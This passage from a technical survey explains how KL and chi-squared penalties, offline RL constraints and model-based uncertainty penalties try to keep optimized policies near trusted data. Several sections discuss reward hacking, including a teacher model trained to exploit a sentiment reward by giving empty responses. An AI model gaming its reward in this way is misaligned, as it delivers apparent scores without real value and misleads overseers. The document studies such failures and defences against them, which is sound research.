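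In practice, training may never reach the optimum. It mainly reinforces responses it samples, and 100,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million response. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) therefore distinguish exact support from *empirical support*, the correct responses whose probability is above some threshold. They cite a theorem that, under standard sampling, ordinary KL-penalized training adds nothing to the empirical support. This protection comes from limited search, so it weakens as developers sample more.

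### What a rare output costs

If the policy always chooses from a set of responses with total reference probability p, its KL divergence from the reference is at least ln(1/p). The policy reaches this minimum by keeping the reference's relative probabilities inside the set. Each probability is then multiplied by 1/p, so the log ratio is ln(1/p) for every response in the set. For a set with a reference probability of one in a million, the minimum is about 13.8 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

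The KL divergence is much smaller when a policy uses the set only occasionally. If the policy chooses from the set 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference, the divergence is only 0.08, even though the policy produces those responses 10,000 times as often as the reference does.

Cohen and colleagues trained language models with fixed KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. With 10 nats, a policy can always choose from a set of outputs whose probability under the reference model is about one in 22,000. With 20, the set can be as rare as one in 485 million. Always choosing from a one-in-a-million set would therefore exceed the smaller budget but fall well within the larger one.

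One recommendation is to look at the total KL divergence instead of the average per token, because a small average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 15 nats over 300 tokens. An average over prompts can also hide a drastic change on a few of them, as TRPO's average over states can hide a drastic change in a few states.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true utility and error. It shows that the KL penalty can fail if the reward has a *heavy tail* under the reference model, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

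The proof constructs a policy that makes rewards above t more common. If it raises their total probability to 1/t, they contribute more than 1 to the average reward, because each is larger than t. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
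|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

The average reward rises by roughly 1 to 1.5 in every case. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows, even for a target gain of 100 or a million. With the light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain.

If true utility has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence also keeps average utility close to the reference's. Developers could then see an enormous reward from a policy that is not noticeably better or worse than the reference, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". But if harm also has a heavy tail, because rare responses can do extreme harm, the same construction gives a policy with a tiny KL divergence and very high average harm.

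The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. A bounded reward also removes the problem, but it can introduce another. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and one with about 7 billion. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards, on extremely unlikely strings. Using the best string 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction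 of possible strings, so larger errors remain possible, and later reward models could behave differently.

Even when errors are light-tailed, the KL penalty can fail if they depend on true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises utility without limit if utility is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. For example, if both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum raises each by 1/β on average, where β is the penalty's weight, so half the gain in reward is a gain in utility. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice. In their counterexample, errors occur only on responses of middling utility, so the highest rewards come almost entirely from errors, and selecting for them doesn't improve utility. This kind of dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues (2023) found that optimizing against small reward models eventually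 made responses worse.

### When the reference is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues question the use of a language model as the reference. A model trained on human text imitates people, and the penalty measures the policy's distance from that imitation. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the human distribution.

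They prove that this gap can be large for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight:

1. Take any explanation that fits people's past behavior.
2. Change it to predict the same behavior until some event E, and near-maximal pursuit of the reward afterward.
3. If E has never happened, both versions have made the same predictions, so the data can't favor either one.
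4. The changed version has less weight only because its program is longer, and each extra bit halves the weight.

If the change takes 20 extra bits, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, so making the switch adds at most 13.9 nats to the policy's KL divergence. A realistic change may need many more bits, but the added divergence doesn't depend on how safely people behaved or on how long the policy acts after the switch. More data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows extremely slowly.

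This argument assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, that the policy is capable enough to get it, and that the imitator is an ideal that nobody could build. To see whether anything similar happens in real models, Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference.

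With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty responses. The student's responses were then empty too, and the sentiment model scored them as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few empty responses used most of the budget. After that, the reference model predicted more of them, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. Another language model picked the reference model's conversations over the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

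Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was more than 10 nats from real human behavior. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to a simple pattern with little KL penalty, but it doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies tend to be simple.

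The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible explanation. If one explanation gives actions A and B probabilities of 1 and 0, and another gives 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. Provided the plausible explanations include the true one, any policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the people it imitates. Nobody has a practical version yet, and it may need to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations.

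### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the ratio and subtracts 1, so it penalizes outputs that are rare under π₀ far more. If the policy always chooses from a set of responses with a total probability of one in a million under π₀, the KL penalty is 13.8 and the χ² penalty is 999,999. If it chooses from that set 1% of the time, the penalties are 0.08 and about 100.

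Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the better measure of how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses, then

**average error under the policy ≤ e × √(1 + χ²)**

Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is 0.1. If the policy's χ² divergence from the reference model is 3, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses can't exceed 0.2. (A version of this bound has been proved, up to a constant, for differences in reward between two responses.) But a reward model with the same root-mean-square error can still be wrong by 100 on a set of responses that the reference model produces one time in a million. If the policy chooses from this set 1% of the time, the average error on its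 responses is 1, ten times the root-mean-square error, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. A low KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that the policy still produces the kind of responses on which people have checked the reward model.

Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties in a method called χPO. If rewards range from 0 to R, optimization with a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21. χPO can still make a very rare response likely if β is small enough, but for a one-in-a-million response, β would have to be around one-millionth of the reward range.

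In one of their examples, a common, mediocre response has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, and all other responses have a reward of 0. If each rare response has a probability of 0.0005, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither, and the reward model may then swap their rewards. If it does, the KL penalty with β = 0.05 puts 96% of the probability on the worthless rare response, while the combined penalty puts 0.5% there and 99% on the common one. A larger β improves the result with the KL penalty, but no value puts more than about 94% on the common response.

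Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach χ² from a different assumption, that the specified reward and the true reward have a correlation r under the reference policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

**true gain ≥ [specified gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r**

Suppose r is 0.8 and the specified reward rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward must rise by at least 0.35 standard deviations, but if χ² is 4, the bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Using the bound to set the penalty requires an estimate of r, so someone has to judge a sample of the reference model's behavior by the true standard. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

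In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

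Whether the penalty compared only actions or also the states the policy reached made a bigger difference in some of the other tests. In a diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in actions but eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels. Policies trained with a penalty on actions did no better than the reference policy. Penalties on both states and actions cut the loss by about a third, with almost the same result for KL and χ². The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for a system that acts over many steps.

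All these scores use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers normally can't measure. The χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, though, which would make them easier to use.

### What each direction of KL forbids

The penalty so far has been KL(policy‖reference), often called *reverse KL*. *Forward KL* is KL(reference‖policy). Suppose the reference picks A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.1 and never C:

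| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.11 | infinite |
| A 45%, B 5%, C 50% | infinite | 0.69 |

A reverse KL penalty keeps the policy from doing anything the reference never does, but the policy can still drop things the reference does. With forward KL, the policy can add new behavior but can't completely drop any of the reference's. Suppose the reference gives a certain response one time in a million, and the policy gives it half the time while keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The forward KL penalty is only about 0.69 nats, so it does little to keep the policy where people have checked the reward model.

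A limit on total variation distance has a similar weakness, since a limit of 0.01 allows C 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses forward KL to encourage the model to leave the reference's support, which may or may not produce new reasoning abilities. Its rewards come from checking answers to math problems, which is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. Lee and colleagues object that forward KL also moves probability to useless responses, and that removing the penalty risks reward hacking. They keep reverse KL but multiply the reference probabilities by a factor that favors less explored responses.

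Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, also want a weaker penalty on rare tokens, the opposite of what χ² provides. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math, accuracy was 61% without a penalty and 51% with reverse KL, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, was 0.35 without the penalty and 0.48 with it. Their alternative compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference, and they report that it keeps most of both benefits. However, if the policy makes up 80% of the mixture, the penalty cannot exceed ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats per token. The penalty for always choosing a token that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference would then be 0.22 nats instead of 13.8, so avoiding a bad token would depend on the reward being accurate for it.

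## Restricting actions to those in the data: offline reinforcement learning

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records or a robot's logs. The policy can't try any actions until training is over, whereas training with a reference model still produces new text for the reward model to score. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The policy that generated the records is called the *behavior policy*. It may combine the choices of many people or programs, and usually nobody knows the probabilities with which it chose actions.

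### How one untested action spoils earlier states

Most offline methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterward. For each record, *Q-learning* moves Q(s, a) toward the target

**r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)**

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The reward and the next state come from the data, but the maximum covers every action possible in s′, including actions nobody took there. For those, Q is a neural network's guess, and the maximum favors guesses that are too high.

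Suppose a warehouse robot at a junction can stop for a reward of 2 or enter a corridor for no immediate reward. In the corridor, the data contain only slow driving, which earns 1. Fast driving would cause a crash and a reward of −10, but the network's estimate is 5. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| | Maximum over all actions | Maximum over recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of being in the corridor | 5 | 1 |
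| Estimated value of entering it | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Value of stopping | 2 | 2 |
| Choice at the junction | enter | stop |
| True return | −9 | 2 |

The data cover both actions at the junction, yet the estimate for entering is five times too high. If we forbade fast driving only after training, the robot would still enter the corridor, drive slowly and earn 0.9 instead of 2. The restriction therefore has to apply to the value targets during training as well as to the final policy.

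The error can also compound. Suppose an action earns 1 and leads back to the same state, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its true value is 10. If the network always rates some untested action 20% higher than this one, each update multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and adds 1. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches about 574 after 50 updates and keeps growing. If the robot could try the overrated action, the results would soon show its actual value.

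### The experiments that exposed the problem

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) demonstrated the effect in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. One agent controlled the robot, and a second agent learned only from recorded data. They tried three datasets:

1. Everything the first agent recorded in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions.
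2. The first agent's records as they arrived, so that both agents trained on the same data at the same time.
3. A million steps recorded from an agent that had already learned the task.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three cases. The second case is the most informative, because both agents used the same algorithm and data. But when the first agent overrated an action, it tried that action, and the result went into the data. The second agent couldn't correct its own mistakes this way.

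Expert data didn't help either. The second agent's value estimates diverged, and it soon chose actions the expert would not have taken. An expert makes few mistakes, so its data contain little information about what happens after one.

### Four kinds of constraint

Mao and colleagues sort the remedies by which actions or policies they allow. Here π is the learned policy and β the behavior policy.

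| Constraint | What it allows | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Density | policies whose divergence from β is at most ε | TD3+BC, CQL (implicitly) |
| Support | any action with β(a\|s) above ε | BCQ, BEAR, SPOT |
| Sample | only the actions recorded in that state | IQL |
| Neighborhood | any action within a distance ε of a recorded one | ANQ |

### Staying close to the behavior policy

TD3+BC has the simplest restriction. Its policy outputs a single action π(s) in each state, and training maximizes a scaled Q(s, π(s)) minus the squared distance (π(s) − a)² to the recorded action a. The method needs no model of the behavior policy. The penalty applies to the policy, but it also affects the value targets, because they use the policy's action instead of a maximum over all actions.

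A squared-distance penalty can be lower for an action nobody took than for the actions in the data. Suppose drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 half the time and to +1 half the time. Steering to −1 has an average penalty of 2, while driving straight at the obstacle has a penalty of 1.

CQL puts its restriction in the value function. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its extra loss as c times the difference between the average Q of the policy's actions and the average Q of the recorded ones. Minimizing this together with the squared error of the value update lowers Q and pushes the policy back toward the data. If Q is a simple table of values, the result is

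**Q(s, a) = target − (c/2) × [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]**

CQL doesn't need a behavior model either, because the records supply the samples from β. If an action has no records, CQL lowers its value without limit. But CQL also distorts the values of actions that the data cover. For example, if c is 1, β picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and π picks each with probability 0.5, then CQL lowers B's value by 2 and raises A's by 0.22.

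All density constraints work poorly when the behavior policy is mostly bad. The data may contain an excellent action, but the constraint would rule out a policy that always took it, because the behavior policy rarely did.

### Staying within the support

A support constraint would allow that excellent action no matter how rare it was. However, it is hard to tell which actions have support, because the dataset contains samples, not probabilities.

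BCQ, proposed by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, it draws several actions from the model, lets a second network adjust each one slightly, and picks the one with the highest Q. It does the same when it calculates value targets. An action that the behavior policy takes 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of being among 10 samples, so BCQ can miss rare good actions. The generative model may also produce actions that aren't in the data, and picking the highest Q favors those whose Q is overestimated.

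BEAR samples a few actions from the policy and a few from a model of the behavior policy, and penalizes the policy for the difference between them, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. When the samples are small, this measure reacts mainly to actions outside the behavior policy's support. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) object in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that BEAR relies heavily on this property even though the only evidence for it comes from experiments.

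Their own method, SPOT, estimates the behavior policy's density with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each action into a random code and reconstructs it. The policy then maximizes

**Q(s, π(s)) + λ log β̂(π(s)|s)**

where β̂ is the estimated density and λ sets the strength of the restriction. As with TD3+BC, the restriction reaches the value targets through the policy.

A true support constraint would require log β̂ to exceed a threshold in every state. There are too many states to enforce this, so Wu and colleagues derive SPOT from a limit on the average. Like TRPO's limit on an average, this allows extreme values in a few states. If the average must be at least −3, log β̂ can be −1 in 95% of states and −41 in the other 5%, where the density would be about 10^−18.

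Inside the support, SPOT also favors common actions over rare ones, as a density constraint does. If one action has nine times the density of another, it gets a bonus of 2.2λ over the other.

### Recorded actions and their neighbors

IQL never evaluates Q for untested actions in its value updates. It replaces the maximum in the target with V(s′), a separate estimate that it fits to the values of recorded actions. The fit weights errors by κ when the recorded action's value is above V and by 1 − κ when it is below, so a κ above 0.5 pushes V toward the values of the better actions.

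Suppose 90% of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and 10% are worth 1. The average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. With κ = 0.9, V is 0.5, and with κ = 0.99 it is 0.92. If only 1% of the actions are worth 1, V with κ = 0.9 drops to 0.08. IQL can therefore undervalue states where good actions are rare. Raising κ reduces this error, but raising it too far makes training unstable.

IQL gets a policy by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those with a high advantage, and it needs no behavior model. The policy can outperform the behavior policy by joining good parts of different recordings, but IQL cannot search for an action better than all the recorded ones. The imitation step can still produce untested actions if the policy network blends two recorded ones.

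ANQ, the method from Mao and colleagues, searches a small region around each recorded action and uses the best value it finds there to train a second value estimate in the same way as IQL. Its policy then imitates the improved actions. The search radius depends on the recorded action's advantage A:

**radius = ε × exp(−αA)**

With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, an action with an advantage of −1 gets a radius of 0.27, and one with an advantage of +1 gets 0.037. The reasoning is that poor actions tend to be more scattered than expert actions and leave more room for improvement.

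Mao and colleagues' theorem about covering the support with neighborhoods requires many samples from a single state. A robot's logs rarely contain exactly the same state twice, so most states have one recorded action and one neighborhood. Mao and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the network, that its Q can't change much within a small radius. This doesn't limit the error, because the true value can still drop sharply within that radius. If turning a wheel slightly further sends a robot off a ledge, a smooth Q will overestimate the value of that turn.

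### Changing only the noise

Several recent methods build the restriction into a generative policy. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *ReFORM*, use a *flow*, a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small movements. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw noise z from a ball of fixed radius and pair it with a recorded action a.
2. Train a network to predict the displacement a − z at points on the line between them.
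3. To imitate the behavior policy, draw new noise from the ball and follow the predicted movements for 10 steps.
4. Train a second flow to choose noise that leads to actions with a high Q. If one of its steps would leave the ball, remove the outward part of that step.

The optimizer can change only the noise, so it can choose only actions that the imitation model could have produced. It can choose a rare action every time without a penalty. The same restriction applies to value targets and the final policy. Confining the noise to the ball is essential. In a test with ordinary Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, the method learned nothing.

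Zhang and colleagues prove that ReFORM's optimized policy stays inside the support of the imitation policy, which can differ from that of the behavior policy. They acknowledge that ReFORM inherits any untested actions the imitation policy produces.

Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a continuous network can't split a ball, which is connected, into two separate pieces. If the recorded drivers steered only to −1 or +1, every angle in between must still come from some noise value, including the angle that points straight at the obstacle. Random noise may rarely produce that angle, but an optimizer that controls the noise can choose it every time. ReFORM also trains a faster, one-step copy of the imitation for use in its value updates, and the copy adds more errors.

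### Results on 40 tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested ReFORM on OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks. A four-legged robot crosses a maze, or an arm moves one cube, two cubes, or several objects in a scene. Each of these environments has five tasks, with one dataset from an expert and one from a very poor, noisy policy.

One baseline was FQL, which penalizes the squared distance between its action and the imitation policy's action for the same noise. Limiting the average squared distance can't rule out untested actions, because moving 1% of actions 0.1 units beyond the data adds only 0.0001 to that average. Another baseline, DSRL, also changes only the noise, but it uses Gaussian noise with a limit that its developers chose separately for each environment.

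We averaged the published scores over the five tasks in each group. A score of 0 is the worst return any method got on a task, and 100 is the best.

| Task and data | FQL, tuned penalty | FQL, a tenth of that penalty | DSRL | ReFORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, expert | 78 | 3 | 82 | 71 |
| Maze, noisy | 0 | 58 | 0 | 72 |
| One cube, expert | 79 | 62 | 67 | 93 |
| One cube, noisy | 66 | 96 | 34 | 99 |
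| Two cubes, expert | 27 | 14 | 41 | 85 |
| Two cubes, noisy | 6 | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Scene, expert | 80 | 28 | 91 | 83 |
| Scene, noisy | 60 | 95 | 30 | 80 |

ReFORM had the highest average in four of the eight groups and the highest overall average, 81, compared with 53 for DSRL. It used the same settings throughout. FQL and DSRL used settings that earlier researchers had tuned on the expert data, which puts them at a disadvantage on the noisy data. Choosing the better penalty for FQL in each group would raise FQL's overall average from 49 to 68, still below ReFORM's.

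The right penalty strength for FQL depends heavily on the data. In the maze, the stronger penalty worked well with expert data and failed completely with noisy data, while the weaker one did the reverse. A support constraint avoids some tuning of the penalty because it doesn't pull the policy toward bad actions that happen to be common.

On six mazes from D4RL, an older benchmark, tuned FQL averaged 84 and ReFORM 81. ReFORM also takes about twice as long as FQL to train.

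### Errors inside the support

A support constraint does not correct Q's errors on supported actions. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to get around a wall. Without a support constraint, the agent chose untested actions and failed. With one, its policy settled on almost a single action where Q had a false peak, and the agent got stuck at the wall.

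LASER adds a reward for *entropy*, which is higher when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. The best distribution over the noise z in each state is then proportional to exp(Q/α) inside the ball, where α is the weight on entropy. The policy still favors high values of Q but doesn't put all its probability on one peak. The agent also tried more varied actions during training, which smoothed out the false peak, and it reached its target.

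The LASER paper also found a fault in ReFORM. When a step points straight out of the ball, removing its outward part cancels the whole step, so the noise stays where it was instead of moving to the edge. This prevents ReFORM from reaching the highest values, but it also keeps the noise spread out, which may be part of why ReFORM works.

LASER came within 5% of the best average success rate in 34 of 40 OGBench settings, in a comparison that included ReFORM, FQL and DSRL. Its own hyperparameters were the same for every task, but two that all the methods shared varied by environment. In a test on one task, its results were similar across a fourfold range of entropy weights. LASER's guarantee has the same weakness as ReFORM's because it also depends on an imitation.

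LASER is also closer to a density constraint than its description suggests. The flow generates the imitation from evenly spread noise, so rewarding evenly spread noise pulls the policy toward the imitation. If the flow is exactly invertible, the entropy reward is equivalent to a penalty on KL(policy‖imitation). Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by training the imitation with unevenly spread noise and leaving the entropy reward unchanged. The final success rate was similar, but they tested only one task.

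### Using the flow to estimate density

Flow Actor-Critic uses a flow to estimate the behavior policy's density, then lowers Q where the density is too low. The weight on this penalty is

**w = max(0, 1 − β̂(a|s)/ε)**

An action whose estimated density is at or above the threshold ε gets no penalty, one at half the threshold gets half the full weight, and one at zero gets the full weight. This avoids CQL's distortion of well-covered actions. The policy also has a distance penalty like FQL's, but it can be weaker because Q is no longer inflated outside the data.

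Chae and colleagues chose a density model by comparing several on two-dimensional data with four clusters. A single Gaussian put its peak in the empty center. A VAE found the clusters but also generated points between them, and its density estimate was poor, which is a concern for SPOT. A diffusion model with 50 steps generated good samples, but its density estimate barely separated the clusters. A flow model generated good samples and also estimated the density well.

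Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to images of house numbers, even though the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart. The problem may be milder for robot actions, which have far fewer dimensions than photographs. Chae and colleagues prove that their penalty leaves Q unchanged for recorded actions above the density threshold and lowers it without limit for actions outside the support. The proof assumes that no untested action gets an estimated density above the threshold. They consider such an error highly unlikely, but an optimizer will move toward these actions if Q overrates them.

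Chae and colleagues report that Flow Actor-Critic gets better results than earlier methods on D4RL and OGBench. The main tests of ReFORM and LASER didn't include it, so they don't show which approach is better.

### One scale for three constraints

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, argue that support constraints, density constraints and imitation are points on a single scale. They start from the same average limit on log β as SPOT and add an entropy reward with weight α. The best policy is then

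**π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α) × β(a|s)^(λ/α)**

where λ is the strength of the limit. Suppose β picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, B is worth 1, A is worth 0, and α is 0.5:

| λ | Position on the scale | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | support constraint | 88% |
| 0.5 (equal to α) | KL density constraint | 45% |
| 1 | between density and imitation | 8% |
| 2 | close to imitation | 0.1% |

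At λ = 0, how often the behavior policy chose B no longer matters. At λ = α, the formula matches the optimum for a KL penalty toward a reference model. An invertible version of LASER also corresponds to λ = α.

With a large λ, the policy almost always picks A, the most common action, rather than copying the 90–10 split. At λ = 0, β drops out of the formula, which then allows untested actions. If the network's value estimate for an untested action C were 5, C would get nearly all the probability. The support constraint comes instead from the training step, which imitates only recorded actions, with weights proportional to exp(A(s, a)/α)/β(a|s), where A(s, a) is the advantage. This step needs an estimate of β, and if the estimate for a rare action is ten times too low, the action gets ten times too much weight.

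Han and colleagues use the scale in an algorithm called ACPO, which adjusts λ during training. It raises λ when the average log density of the policy's actions is below a set limit and lowers λ when the average is above it. They report strong results on D4RL and a newer benchmark, NeoRL2. Users don't have to choose a type of constraint in advance, but they still have to set the density limit and an entropy weight. Like SPOT, ACPO enforces the limit only on average.

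The scale also helps explain why Han and colleagues group TD3+BC with imitation, while Mao and colleagues call it a density constraint.

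## Penalties and stopping rules for learned dynamics and design models

The offline methods above learn which actions are good without learning what those actions do. *Model-based* methods use the same records to train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. An optimizer can then test policies in the model, including policies that take actions not in the records. This helps when the data come from a poor policy or a different task. But the dynamics model is a surrogate, so the optimizer can exploit its errors.

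### How small errors add up

Training checks the dynamics model one step at a time from recorded states, but a plan needs many steps, and after the first, the model's input is its own previous prediction. Suppose each step enlarges the existing error in a robot's predicted position by 10% and adds another 0.01 meters. The prediction is off by 0.16 meters after 10 steps and by 11.6 meters after 50. Long before step 50, the model may be predicting from states unlike any in the data, where its one-step errors are larger too.

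*RENEW* (2026) explains that a policy that plans in an offline model will find and exploit the model's unreliable transitions. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) planned without safeguards in a learned model for four simulated walking robots. The policies did about as well as earlier offline methods at first, but on three of the robots they got worse after a few hundred updates.

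### MOReL stops at unfamiliar actions

MOReL changes the decision process in which the policy trains:

1. Train a dynamics model on the recorded transitions.
2. Label a state–action pair "known" if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the true dynamics is guaranteed to be at most α. Label all other pairs "unknown".
3. Add a state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step.
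4. Send every unknown pair to HALT. Known pairs keep the model's transitions and their usual rewards.
5. Find the best policy in this modified process.

If rewards lie between −R and R and κ equals R, HALT is the worst possible future. Entering it can't make a policy look better than it is, so only errors on known pairs can. If the starting states are known exactly, the guarantee is

**value in the modified process ≤ true value + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²**

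This makes the modified value an approximate lower bound. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, it can exceed the true value by up to 19.8, on a scale from −100 to 100. With α = 0.01, that limit rises to 198, nearly the full width of the scale.

HALT must also carry a large enough penalty. If every ordinary step had a reward of −1 and HALT had a reward of 0, training would favor policies that enter unfamiliar states, because reaching HALT would end the penalties.

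Nobody can guarantee α in practice, because the true dynamics are unknown. Kidambi and colleagues instead train four networks from different starting weights and label a pair "known" if no two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold.

### MOPO subtracts a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, keep the learned transitions everywhere and change the reward to

**r(s, a) − λu(s, a)**

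where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To see when this gives a lower bound, let G(s, a) be the average true value of the next state the model predicts, minus the average true value of the next state that actually follows. Adding up these differences along the model's own trajectories gives

**value in the model − true value = γ × (expected discounted sum of G)**

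The penalized value is therefore a lower bound if λu is at least γ|G| for every state and action. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that G depends on the policy's true value function, which is unknown. Yu and colleagues use a worst-case bound instead. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no true value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), so it is enough for u to be at least the total variation distance and for λ to be γr_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99. A total variation distance of 0.01 then gives a penalty of at least 0.99, nearly the largest reward a step can give.

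Under these conditions, MOPO's policy earns at least what any other policy π earns, minus 2λ times π's expected total uncertainty in the model. This has the same form as the farmer's guarantee of 2c(x\*), and here too, large overestimates for other policies do no harm.

The version that Yu and colleagues tested doesn't meet the conditions. Each network in its ensemble predicts a next state and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and the user sets λ by hand. A predicted standard deviation also partly measures randomness in the environment instead of the model's error. For a coin toss, it is high even if the model has the odds right. A network can also predict the wrong state with a small standard deviation. MOPO does limit how much errors accumulate by starting its simulated runs from recorded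 states and keeping them short.

### A three-move plan

Suppose a warehouse robot has three moves to deliver a package. It can follow an aisle that the data cover well, or take a ramp at a speed that does not appear in the data. The model predicts that the ramp leads to an early delivery with a reward of 10, but the robot actually tips over and receives a reward of −10. Rewards are not discounted.

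| | Aisle | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 |
| True rewards | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 |
| Uncertainty u | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.2 |
| MOPO's value, λ = 1 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| MOPO's value, λ = 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| MOPO's value, λ = 10 | 3 | −10 |
| MOReL's value, threshold 1, κ = 10 | 6 | −8 |

MOPO switches from the ramp to the aisle once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 3.2. At λ = 4 it makes the right choice, but its estimate of the ramp's value is still 11.2 too high. The estimate becomes a lower bound on the true value only when λ reaches about 9.1. A penalty can therefore work well in tests without supporting any guarantee.

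### When a large predicted gain outweighs the penalty

If the model predicted a reward of 20 for the early delivery instead of 10, MOPO with λ = 4 would value the ramp at 13.2 and choose it again. Any predicted reward above 11.6 would lead to the same choice. MOReL would still halt after the second move, whatever the model predicted beyond it.

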